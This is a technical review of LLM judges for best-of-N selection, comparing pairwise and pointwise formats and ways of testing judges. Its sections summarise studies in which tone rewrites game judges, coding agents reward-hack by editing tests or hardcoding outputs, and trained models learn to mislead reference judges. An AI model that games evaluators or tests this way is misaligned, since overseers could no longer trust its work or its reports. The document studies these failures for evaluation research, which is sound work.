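The third candidate wins either way. *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) notes that the same holds for a broad class of models in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between two latent scores. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) points out that candidates with different scores can tie if the curve linking score difference to the chance of winning has flat stretches. Their order still cannot reverse.

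Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the verdicts does not help either. *fev-bench* (2025) proves that fitted scores and average win rates give the same ranking when every pair has been compared equally often.

Real judges follow a single latent score only approximately. If they followed one exactly, the more likely verdicts could never form a cycle. Wang and colleagues measured inconsistency rates of up to 23% for pairwise verdicts from Llama 3.1 8B and under 3% for GPT-4o, while pointwise scores were almost perfectly consistent. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that inconsistency generally grew as the compared models became closer in performance, and that a weaker judge was less consistent. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests whether any single score could explain a model's choices, and its title indicates that several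 orderings predict them better than one.

Because of these departures, one format may be easier to game than the other. Let g again be the true difference in quality between two answers and c the effect of tone. A tone that favours the worse answer changes the winner only if c is larger than g, so pairwise judging is easier to game if showing the judge both answers together makes c larger relative to g.

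### A confident tone on the losing answer

Tripathi and colleagues tested this with distractor features, which are properties irrelevant to the stated criterion that may still sway a judge. They took pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench and recorded which one each judge preferred. OpenAI's o3-mini then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordy or flattering, with instructions to keep every fact and figure, including wrong ones. The table shows how often the rewritten answer became the preferred one, averaged over four judges:

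| Change to the losing answer | Flips with scores | Flips with comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| More assertive | 9.0% | 35.5% |
| Wordier | 9.3% | 35.2% |
| More flattering | 9.7% | 34.9% |

The judges were one small and one large model from each of the Llama and Qwen2.5 families. Size made no consistent difference. The researchers combined pairwise verdicts from both orders, so position bias does not explain the gap.

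A flip in this test is not necessarily a mistake, because MT-Bench questions are open-ended and the researchers did not check which answer was better. Some verdicts may also have flipped only because o3-mini reworded the answer.

Another of their tests used formatting rules that a program can check. One prompt asked for a camera advertisement that was in double quotes, contained the word "innovative" and had no more than four words capitalised for emphasis. For each prompt, one answer followed all three rules and others broke one, two or all three. The judges were told to assess only the formatting.

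Both large judges usually identified the better answer in either format, especially when the worse one broke several rules. Making the rule-breaking answer more assertive sharply reduced pairwise accuracy, most of all when that answer broke only one or two rules, but hardly changed pointwise accuracy. This is stronger evidence than the flips on MT-Bench because the judges more often preferred an answer that was verifiably worse.

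Tripathi and colleagues also made answers from low-ranked models more assertive and recalculated a leaderboard. These models climbed considerably under pairwise judging and moved less under pointwise scoring. But the models they list as low-ranked under pointwise scoring include GPT-4, even though the pool also contained two much weaker models, Alpaca-13B and Vicuna-13B. The pointwise ranking therefore seems to have been wrong before any answers were changed.

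### How much of the gap comes from ties

Tied scores may explain much of the difference in flip rates, because when a judge gives two answers the same score, there is no preference to reverse. On pairs of answers that followed the formatting rules equally well, pointwise scores tied 85% to 93% of the time, while pairwise verdicts tied 2% to 7% of the time.

Tripathi and colleagues count the ties as correct because the answers were equally good. In best-of-N selection, though, a pairwise judge's preference for the more confident of two equally good candidates does no harm.

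Ties do make selection worse when the candidates differ in quality. Suppose the better answer scores 6 and the worse one 5, and a confident tone raises the 5 to a 6. This does not count as a flip, but the better answer's chance of being returned drops from 100% to 50%. The flip rate for scores therefore understates the damage to selection.

The tie rates are also hard to reconcile with the described method. Tripathi and colleagues say they used expected scores, which should almost never tie exactly, so they presumably counted ties after rounding. A system that used the unrounded scores would have few ties, so a small effect of tone could decide between candidates with close scores.

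Yagubyan found a similar contrast between the formats. Two small OpenAI judges gave the answers in 29 pairs average scores that differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a 10-point scale, yet they often chose a clear winner when comparing the answers directly. Yagubyan concludes that forced choices can exaggerate weak preferences. But the answers averaged more than 9 out of 10, leaving little room for scores to differ, and the study had no reference labels to establish which format was right. In Landesberg's audit, comparisons usually identified the better answer when scores tied, so at least some of the preferences that appear only in comparisons reflect quality.

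A rough calculation shows how much distraction it would take to cancel the advantage of comparing. In that audit, pairwise verdicts agreed with the labels on about 80% of pairs, and pointwise scores agreed on about 60% with ties counted as coin tosses. About half of the 60% came from lucky coin tosses and half from correct untied scores. Suppose the worse answer in every pair has a distractor feature that the better one lacks, and that this reverses 35% of the correct comparisons and 9% of the correct untied scores:

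pairwise accuracy = 0.80 × (1 − 0.35) = 52%

pointwise accuracy = 0.60 − 0.30 × 0.09 ≈ 57%

Pointwise judging would then be better. If only a share f of the worse answers had this advantage, the two formats would be equally accurate when

0.80 − 0.28f = 0.60 − 0.027f

which gives f ≈ 0.79. Pairwise judging would keep its lead unless about four in five of the worse answers had the more appealing style. The inputs come from different judges and datasets, and the calculation assumes that tone never breaks a tie in favour of the worse answer. It still suggests that a high flip rate alone is not enough to make pairwise judging the worse choice.

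In an ordinary pool of candidates from one model, the more confident answer may also be the better one. If all the candidates sound equally confident, their tone gives none of them an advantage.

### Assessing each answer alone before comparing

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, found a similar weakness in a test where ties are not the explanation. They used 319 pairs from LLMBar-Adversarial, a dataset in which one answer follows the instruction and the other looks more polished but does not. They also tested 358 ordinary pairs from the chat section of RewardBench. In both tests, the pointwise scores were weighted by probability. The accuracies were:

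| Judge | Adversarial, pointwise | Adversarial, pairwise | Ordinary, pointwise | Ordinary, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 75.7% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 91.9% | 96.1% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 88.5% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 90.2% | 93.9% |

Every judge in the table did better with pointwise judging on the adversarial pairs and with pairwise judging on the ordinary ones. The gap on adversarial pairs was 16 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 2 points, or six pairs, for GPT-4o. Jeong and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B, but they report two different pairwise accuracies for it, 48.6% and 61.4%.

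The researchers read 100 of the judge's explanations that had ended in a wrong verdict, and in 64 of them the judge correctly described the weakness of the answer it chose. In another case, the instruction asked for a single example that illustrates artificial intelligence. One answer described a robotic vacuum cleaner, and the other listed applications from self-driving cars to fraud detection. GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred the list because it covered more.

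Jeong and colleagues' remedy, PREPAIR, separates the assessment from the comparison:

1. Show the judge the question and one answer, and ask for a written assessment.
2. Do the same for the other answer in a separate call.
3. Show the judge both answers with their assessments, and ask which is better.

In the vacuum-cleaner case, the judge assessed the list separately, found that it gave several examples instead of one, and then chose the vacuum cleaner. Across all the adversarial pairs, PREPAIR raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's pairwise accuracy from 36.1% to 54.2% and GPT-4o mini's from 68.0% to 78.1%. GPT-4 improved by three percentage points, and GPT-4o got just one more pair right.

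Separate calls were important for the weaker judges. GPT-3.5 Turbo was only 37.6% accurate when it wrote both assessments within a single pairwise call. Having it write criteria for each question before comparing worked about as well as PREPAIR, with 53.9% accuracy, and combining the two methods gave 58.3%.

A system can reuse each candidate's assessment in all of that candidate's comparisons, so a round robin of 16 candidates would need 136 calls instead of 120, though each comparison would also have to include two assessments. But on ordinary MT-Bench pairs, PREPAIR lowered accuracy by 3.1 points for GPT-4o mini and 2.6 points for GPT-4, and changed it by less than a point for the other two judges.

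Neither Jeong and colleagues nor Tripathi and colleagues ran best-of-N selection. Their judges were models from 2023 and 2024, and their adversarial tests deliberately gave the worse answer the more appealing style. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy of 36.1% is well below chance, which can happen when the wrong answer has the more appealing style in nearly every pair. The studies show that a judge can favor tone over a real difference in quality and that comparing answers can make this worse, but not how often it happens among candidates from one model or how much it affects current judges.

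### When a flawed answer only has to reach the ceiling

Pointwise judging has a different weakness, which is that a flawed answer needs only to tie with good ones for the top score to have the same chance of being selected when ties are broken at random. In the earlier programming problem, 12 of the 16 programs tied for the top score, and only four of the 16 were correct. Breaking that tie at random would return a correct program at most a third of the time, compared with a quarter of the time for picking from all 16 at random.

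In a direct comparison, the flawed answer has to win against a good one. Suppose a good and a flawed answer both have the top score, but the judge tends to prefer one of them when it sees them together. The chance of returning the good answer is then:

| Judge's preference side by side | Tied scores | One comparison | Majority of five comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer, 60% of the time | 50% | 60% | 68% |
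| Flawed answer, 60% of the time | 50% | 40% | 32% |

The last column assumes that errors in the five comparisons are independent. A tie limits both the gain from a judge that can detect the flaw and the loss from one that prefers the flawed answer.

Neither format is consistently harder to manipulate deliberately. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, found that older judges were much easier to mislead when they scored answers than when they compared them. Tripathi and colleagues found the opposite with changes of tone. Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Bias into Bugs*, raised the ratings that five newer judges gave in both formats by changing only the style of answers. This worked even when the researchers averaged pairwise verdicts over both answer orders.

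### Spotting reward hacks by contrast

Code offers a more direct test of whether seeing several attempts helps a judge recognise reward hacking. For example, an AI agent may make a program pass its tests by changing the tests or writing the expected outputs into the code. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) built TRACE, a set of 517 records of coding sessions. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the sessions, and software engineers checked them. The agent did not cheat in 249 of them.

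The researchers asked models to find the cheating in sessions shown alone and in groups of five or ten. GPT-5.2's detection rate was 45% for single sessions and at most 63% for groups. Claude Opus 4.5 had no false alarms on single sessions but missed most of the cheating. Its result improved by 34 points in groups of ten. The models' ability to identify the type of cheating improved most between one session and five, with little further gain at ten.

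The detection rate is a macro F1 score, which averages a measure of accuracy on cheating sessions with the same measure on honest ones, although the researchers sometimes describe it as the share of cheating sessions that a model caught. Tossing a coin for each of the 517 sessions would score about 50%, so GPT-5.2's 45% is very weak. A model that never raised a false alarm would score 45% by catching about one cheating session in eight and, with the same mix of sessions, 63% by catching about one in three.

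Groups helped more when most of the sessions in them were honest. All the models became better at identifying the type of cheating as the honest share rose from 25% to 90%. Comparing attempts may reveal little if a coding agent cheats in the same way in nearly all of them, as with the popular wrong answer to the competition problem.

Some kinds of cheating were hard to find even in groups. The models identified manipulated tests fairly well but were much worse at identifying leaked information or misuse of tools, which depend more on the task's context. They also tended to excuse cheating if the user had accepted the result or the agent had been open about what it did.

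These results support comparative judging, but they do not directly measure pairwise selection. Deshpande and colleagues did not test groups of two, and the sessions in a group appear to come from different tasks. Comparing attempts at the same task, as best-of-N selection does, might make unusual behaviour easier to notice, unless the attempts all contain the same trick. The sessions are also synthetic, so real cheating could be easier or harder to recognise.

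### What happens when models train against a judge

Training puts more reward-hacking pressure on a judge than best-of-N selection does. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small models with ratings from small judges and used a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, as the reference judge. Models trained with judges that did not reason before rating eventually received near-perfect ratings from those judges, while their ratings from the reference judge fell.

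With judges that reasoned before rating, the reference judge's ratings rose too, but this did not mean that the problem was solved. A model with especially high ratings had learned to mislead the reference judge as well, as its outputs showed. Agreement between two judges is therefore weak evidence of quality if the same outputs can mislead both.

Training with pairwise judges produced the same pattern and took about six times as long. A small Llama model trained with a pairwise reasoning judge scored 86% on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard, almost level with OpenAI's o3, by misleading GPT-4.1, the benchmark's judge. The same Llama model trained with a pointwise reasoning judge scored 39%, but that judge was half the size of the pairwise one, so the difference cannot be attributed to the format.

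Singh and colleagues encountered another problem when they trained one model both to write programs and to rate them in pairs. A program's true rating was 1 if it passed all the tests and 0 if it did not. If the model earned partial credit for being close, it could rate every program 0.5 and be guaranteed half the reward without distinguishing good programs from bad ones. The researchers prevented this by rewarding only ratings within 0.2 of the true value.

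The model could also learn to write empty or obviously wrong programs, because these were easy to rate correctly. To prevent this, Singh and colleagues trained the rating task only on pairs with at least one correct program. When each model used its own ratings to choose among 16 candidates, the model trained with both safeguards solved 6.5 to 7.3 percentage points more problems on three programming benchmarks than one trained jointly with pointwise ratings. Both problems could also arise in pointwise judging, where a model could settle on middle scores or make its own programs easier to reject.

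## Testing a judge before it makes the selection

A judge's results on one dataset are a poor guide to its results on another, so a developer needs to test it on the kind of choice it will make in use. The test is a rehearsal of best-of-N selection on prompts with labelled candidates:

1. Draw a random sample of prompts from real use.
2. Generate candidates with the real generator, at its real settings and with the real N.
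3. Run the judge as the finished system will, with the same instructions, call format, order swapping, number of calls and tie-breaking rule.
4. Label every candidate without using the judge.
5. Calculate the within-prompt correlation, tie rate, top-1 accuracy and recovery.
6. Resample the prompts to get an interval for each figure.

Testing a judge at the real N matters because a test with fewer candidates can miss rare errors. Wahi's judge A recovered 88% of the possible gain with four candidates but −35% with 1,000, so it would have passed a test with four.

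For the intervals, Landesberg draws prompts from the sample with replacement, recalculates each figure, and repeats this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Each prompt's candidates stay together, because four answers to one prompt share its difficulty and don't count as four independent pieces of evidence. His estimates of recovery show how many labelled prompts a test needs:

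| Labelled prompts | Estimated recovery | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 21.0% | 18.8% to 23.2% |
| about 2,500 | 20.0% | 17.0% to 23.0% |
| about 1,250 | 22.2% | 18.1% to 26.2% |
| about 500 | 23.2% | 17.3% to 29.1% |

The interval narrows roughly with the square root of the number of prompts, so 100 prompts would put it at about 13 points either side. That is enough to tell a recovery of 20% from one of 60%, but not from one of 30%. To compare two formats, a developer should run both on the same prompts and resample the difference between them.

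The sample of prompts to label should be random. Landesberg also tried labelling more of the prompts where the judge's top two scores were close, but this raised the variance of the estimate by 20% when a quarter of the prompts were labelled and doubled it when half were.

Noisy labels make recovery look too low, because the candidate with the highest label was often rated too high by chance. If four candidates were equally good, one would still appear best, and every judge would seem to miss a gain that did not exist. A developer can solve this by labelling each candidate twice, using the first labels to identify the best candidate and the second to measure its quality. If labelling every candidate twice is too expensive, the developer can label only the judge's choice and one random candidate per prompt, which measures the gain over random choice but not the recovery.

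Measuring how often a judge's individual verdicts are right can't replace testing its selections. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B assess medical and scientific answers against lists of criteria, using either true-or-false verdicts or ratings from 0 to 10. In all four settings, the judge agreed less with three stronger models when it used the 0-to-10 scale. Yet models trained on those ratings did better in seven of eight comparisons, probably because fewer answers had tied totals.

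The same researchers tested best-of-N selection with two judges. The average gain over a single answer rose from 7.8 points with four candidates to 17.2 with 40. The judges appear to have had the same question-specific criteria as the model that graded the results, and gains should be smaller in a system without such criteria.

*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) recommends checking separately whether a judge's output is valid, how the judge treats cloned answers, and whether the judge is useful for the task. In its 102-row study, the results passed every check with cloned answers but failed both strict checks of usefulness.

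### Easy cases flatter a judge

Adding the deliberately unhelpful fifth answer back into Landesberg's main experiment made the same judge look far better:

| Candidates | Global correlation | Agreement on untied pairs | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four ordinary answers | 0.47 | 67.6% | 21.0% |
| With the unhelpful answer | 0.82 | 88.2% | 67.2% |

The judge ranked 98.2% of the pairs with an unhelpful answer correctly, but it was no better at choosing among the other four.

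Recovery can rise this much without changing a single choice. Landesberg's averages imply that random choice among the four ordinary answers yields a quality of about 0.760, the judge's choice 0.778 and perfect choice 0.846:

recovery = (0.778 − 0.760) / (0.846 − 0.760) ≈ 21%

Now add an answer with a quality of 0.16, a value chosen to match the reported result. The average under random choice falls to 0.640. If the judge never picks the bad answer, then

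recovery = (0.778 − 0.640) / (0.846 − 0.640) ≈ 67%

The user gets the same answers as before, and only the standard of comparison has become worse.

A test should therefore exclude bad answers that someone added on purpose, but keep any that the real generator produces. If one in five of the generator's answers is terrible, a judge that avoids them is useful. Reporting agreement separately for close pairs shows whether the judge can also distinguish between answers of similar quality.

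### One sound answer among several flawed ones

A judge's success on pairs is also weak evidence of how it will do on larger groups. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested judges on the work of research agents, which search for information and write reports with citations. A language model inserted one specific flaw into a record of an agent's work or into its final report, leaving the rest unchanged. Two annotators checked that the flaw appeared only in the edited version.

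This produced 472 pairs, of which 140 had flaws in reasoning, 132 in tool use and 200 in the report. Fourteen judges scored each version separately, and a judge succeeded only if it scored the original strictly higher. GPT-OSS-120B had the highest success rate for reasoning (45.7%), and GPT-5.3-Codex had the highest for tool use (54.5%) and reports (47.5%). Ties counted as failures, so a rate below 50% does not mean that the judge did worse than chance.

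The researchers then grouped each original with four to seven flawed versions. Accuracy fell when the original had to score above all of them. The drop was largest for records of the agents' work and smaller for final reports.

Some of this drop is unavoidable, as it was in the earlier test with five programs per problem. A judge that scored at random without ties would succeed on 50% of pairs but only 20% of groups of five, so the drop does not show that the judge gets worse at telling good answers from bad ones in a larger group.

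A wrong choice in this test may also do little harm. One flawed report differs from the original only by a grammatical error, "admit" instead of "admits", while another names the wrong selenium compound. Top-1 accuracy counts choosing either report as the same error, so a test also needs to measure recovery.

GPT-5.4's accuracy on reasoning flaws rose from 37.1% to 55.7% when it rated a single step instead of the whole record. But the researchers could choose that step because they knew which one they had edited. Real candidates can differ at every step, so a system choosing among them would have to rate many steps and combine the results.

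### How much correlation is enough

For best-of-4 selection, Landesberg estimates that 25% recovery requires a within-prompt correlation of 0.17, 50% requires 0.42 and 75% requires 0.76. He suggests that selection becomes useful in practice at a correlation of about 0.4.

These thresholds do not transfer reliably, even among his own experiments. The third column below reads the expected recovery from the thresholds, with straight lines between them:

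| Test | Within-prompt correlation | Expected recovery | Measured recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 0.27 | 35% | 21.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.42 | 50% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.70 | 71% | 69.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.63 | 65% | 86.7% |
| Four answers from one model, 24 prompts | 0.29 | 37% | 2.2% |

Ties at the top, a few terrible answers or one overrated candidate can make the correlation a poor guide to recovery. A very low correlation is a good reason to reject a judge, but a correlation above 0.4 is not enough to approve one.

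The size of the possible gain matters too. In the main experiment, always choosing the best of the four answers scored about 0.086 higher than choosing at random, on a scale from 0 to 1, so a judge that recovered half of that gain would add only 0.043. Whether that justifies generating and judging four answers depends on the application.

### When to call a stronger judge

A system can let a cheap judge handle most prompts and pay for a stronger one on the rest. If the stronger judge always picks the best candidate, then for each prompt

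expected gain = chance of a wrong choice × average loss when the choice is wrong

Suppose the cheap judge has a 60% chance of choosing wrongly on one prompt, but the candidates are so similar that a mistake loses only 0.02. On another prompt it has a 20% chance of choosing wrongly, but a mistake loses 0.30. The expected gain from preventing a mistake is 0.012 on the first prompt and 0.060 on the second, so the system should spend its money on the second, even though the cheap judge is more likely to be right there.

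The margin between the top two scores, the obvious signal, predicted almost nothing in Landesberg's data, where ties made it zero for nearly every prompt. Where it varied, a larger margin went with slightly fewer mistakes, but each mistake lost slightly more quality, so the effects roughly cancelled. When a perfect judge handled a quarter of the prompts, choosing those with the smallest margins gave an average quality of 0.796, compared with 0.795 for choosing at random and 0.834 for the best possible choice.

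In the earlier test on 500 prompts, the spread of five repeated scores was a better signal than the margin. Its correlation with the gain was 0.26, the same as for the width of the 95% interval that the judge gave with its score. Sending the quarter of prompts with the widest intervals to a perfect judge captured 26% of the possible improvement over random routing, and choosing prompts by the spread of repeated scores did about as well. Choosing them by the margin captured 5%.

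The decomposition explains the difference. Wider intervals were associated with slightly more frequent mistakes (a correlation of 0.08) and clearly more serious ones (0.34), so frequency and severity both pushed the gain in the same direction. When repeated scores were more spread out, mistakes were slightly less frequent but much more serious. The intervals were useful even though they were too narrow, with only 74% containing the reference label.

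Asking for an interval raised the output from 6 tokens to 21, while repeated scoring needs four extra calls per candidate. The benefit was modest, with an average quality of 0.808 against 0.798 for random routing. A real stronger judge makes mistakes, so the gain would be smaller in practice. On mathematics problems, the correlation between interval width and gain was only 0.13.

The average score of a prompt's candidates is a clue that is easier to get, because the system already has it. Among prompts whose top candidates tied, choosing perfectly would have gained 0.124 where the average score was below 0.7 and 0.052 where it was above 0.9. Using the average and the margin together to choose which quarter of the prompts to send to a perfect judge captured 18% of the possible improvement.

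Confidence was a much better guide for JEV, the cheap judge that returns probabilities. One likely reason is that Li and colleagues tested it on pairs with a single right verdict, where every mistake is equally bad and only the chance of error matters. They also set the confidence threshold from about 100 labelled pairs. Using a cautious lower estimate of the system's accuracy, instead of the measured accuracy, cut the risk of losing more than two percentage points from about 45% to about 5%. On two harder sets of pairs, the system matched GPT-6 Astra's accuracy but had to send it 74% of the pairs, so it saved only a quarter of the cost.

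The share of pairs that must go to the stronger judge depends on the first judge. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), a newer version of JEV reached 90.7% accuracy on LLMBar while sending 10% of the pairs to Claude Opus, which scored 91.7% alone. With the weaker Kev-4B as the first judge, the system had to send 80% to come within one percentage point of Opus's accuracy. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) found that routing by uncertainty beat random routing with the same number of calls to the stronger judge.

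None of these signals reliably catches errors that the judge makes with confidence. Among pairs where JEV's confidence was at least 0.9, Li and colleagues found that it was wrong on 1.5% of those where the better answer was more elaborately written, but on 7.9% of those where the worse answer was. Such errors are especially dangerous in best-of-N selection, which favours overrated answers, and a confidence threshold would not catch them. A system can guard against this by also sending a small random share of its confident choices to the stronger judge.

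### Forecasting the gain from repeated ratings

Labelling N candidates for every test prompt is expensive, so a forecast from a smaller set of ratings would be useful. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, make one from items that have a judge score and at least two human ratings. Their formula is

gain ≈ A × √d + B × d

where d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of selection pressure introduced earlier.

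The first term comes from imagining a very gentle selection rule that gives each item a weight proportional to e^(t × score). Let C be the covariance between score and human-rated quality, and v the variance of the scores. When t is small, average quality rises by about t × C and the divergence is about t² × v / 2. Solving for t and substituting gives

gain ≈ C × √(2 / v) × √d

so A is C × √(2 / v). The second term corrects for the curve's bend, and a negative B means that the gain is levelling off.

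The forecast worked well under weak selection. For human ratings of summaries at a divergence of 0.10, its average error was 0.017, while the actual gain was 0.215. Leaving out the second term raised the error to 0.031.

But 0.10 is the limit of the range the researchers checked, and best-of-N selection exceeds it at N = 2:

log 2 − 1/2 ≈ 0.193

Of 2,101 cases with N from 2 to 64, only four had a divergence within the range. All four had N = 2 and so many items tied for the top score that selection had little effect. The method's forecasts are therefore not validated for ordinary best-of-N selection.

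Another limitation of the main tests is that they reweight items from the whole pool, so favouring prompts with better answers counts as a gain. Best-of-N selection can only choose among answers to the same prompt, so forecasts based on these tests could be too optimistic.

### Checking parts of an answer

Sometimes no judge can assess a whole answer reliably, but individual claims in it can be checked. *Best-of-Evidence* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses such checks to choose among 16 answers to a question about a medical image. The system lists claims about features such as the type of scan, the body part and the main finding, and records which answers assert or deny each claim. One check can then count in favor of some answers and against others.

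In the ideal case, where 16 candidates cover every combination of four true-or-false claims, checking the four claims identifies the right candidate, while testing whole candidates could take 15 tests. A claim on which all the leading candidates agree is not worth checking, because the result would not change the winner.

The system starts from a majority vote and uses a fixed budget for the checks predicted to affect the choice most. Across four sets of questions, it was 0.26 to 0.58 percentage points more accurate than the vote alone, and the 95% interval for the gain excluded zero on two of them. Only one set showed a clear advantage over checking claims at random.

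Weak checks are the main reason for the small gains. A vision model's verdicts on individual claims scored between 0.50 and 0.54, where 0.5 means no information, while its verdicts on whole answers scored between 0.61 and 0.72. The researchers estimated these values on the same questions they used to test the system, so even the small gains may be slightly overstated.

A judge also cannot select a correct answer when none of the candidates is correct. On the hardest set, the majority vote was wrong on 1,333 of 2,000 questions, and for 706 of those, none of the 16 answers was correct. A test of a judge should report pass@N alongside recovery, because a better generator will help more than a better judge when most failures have no correct candidate.
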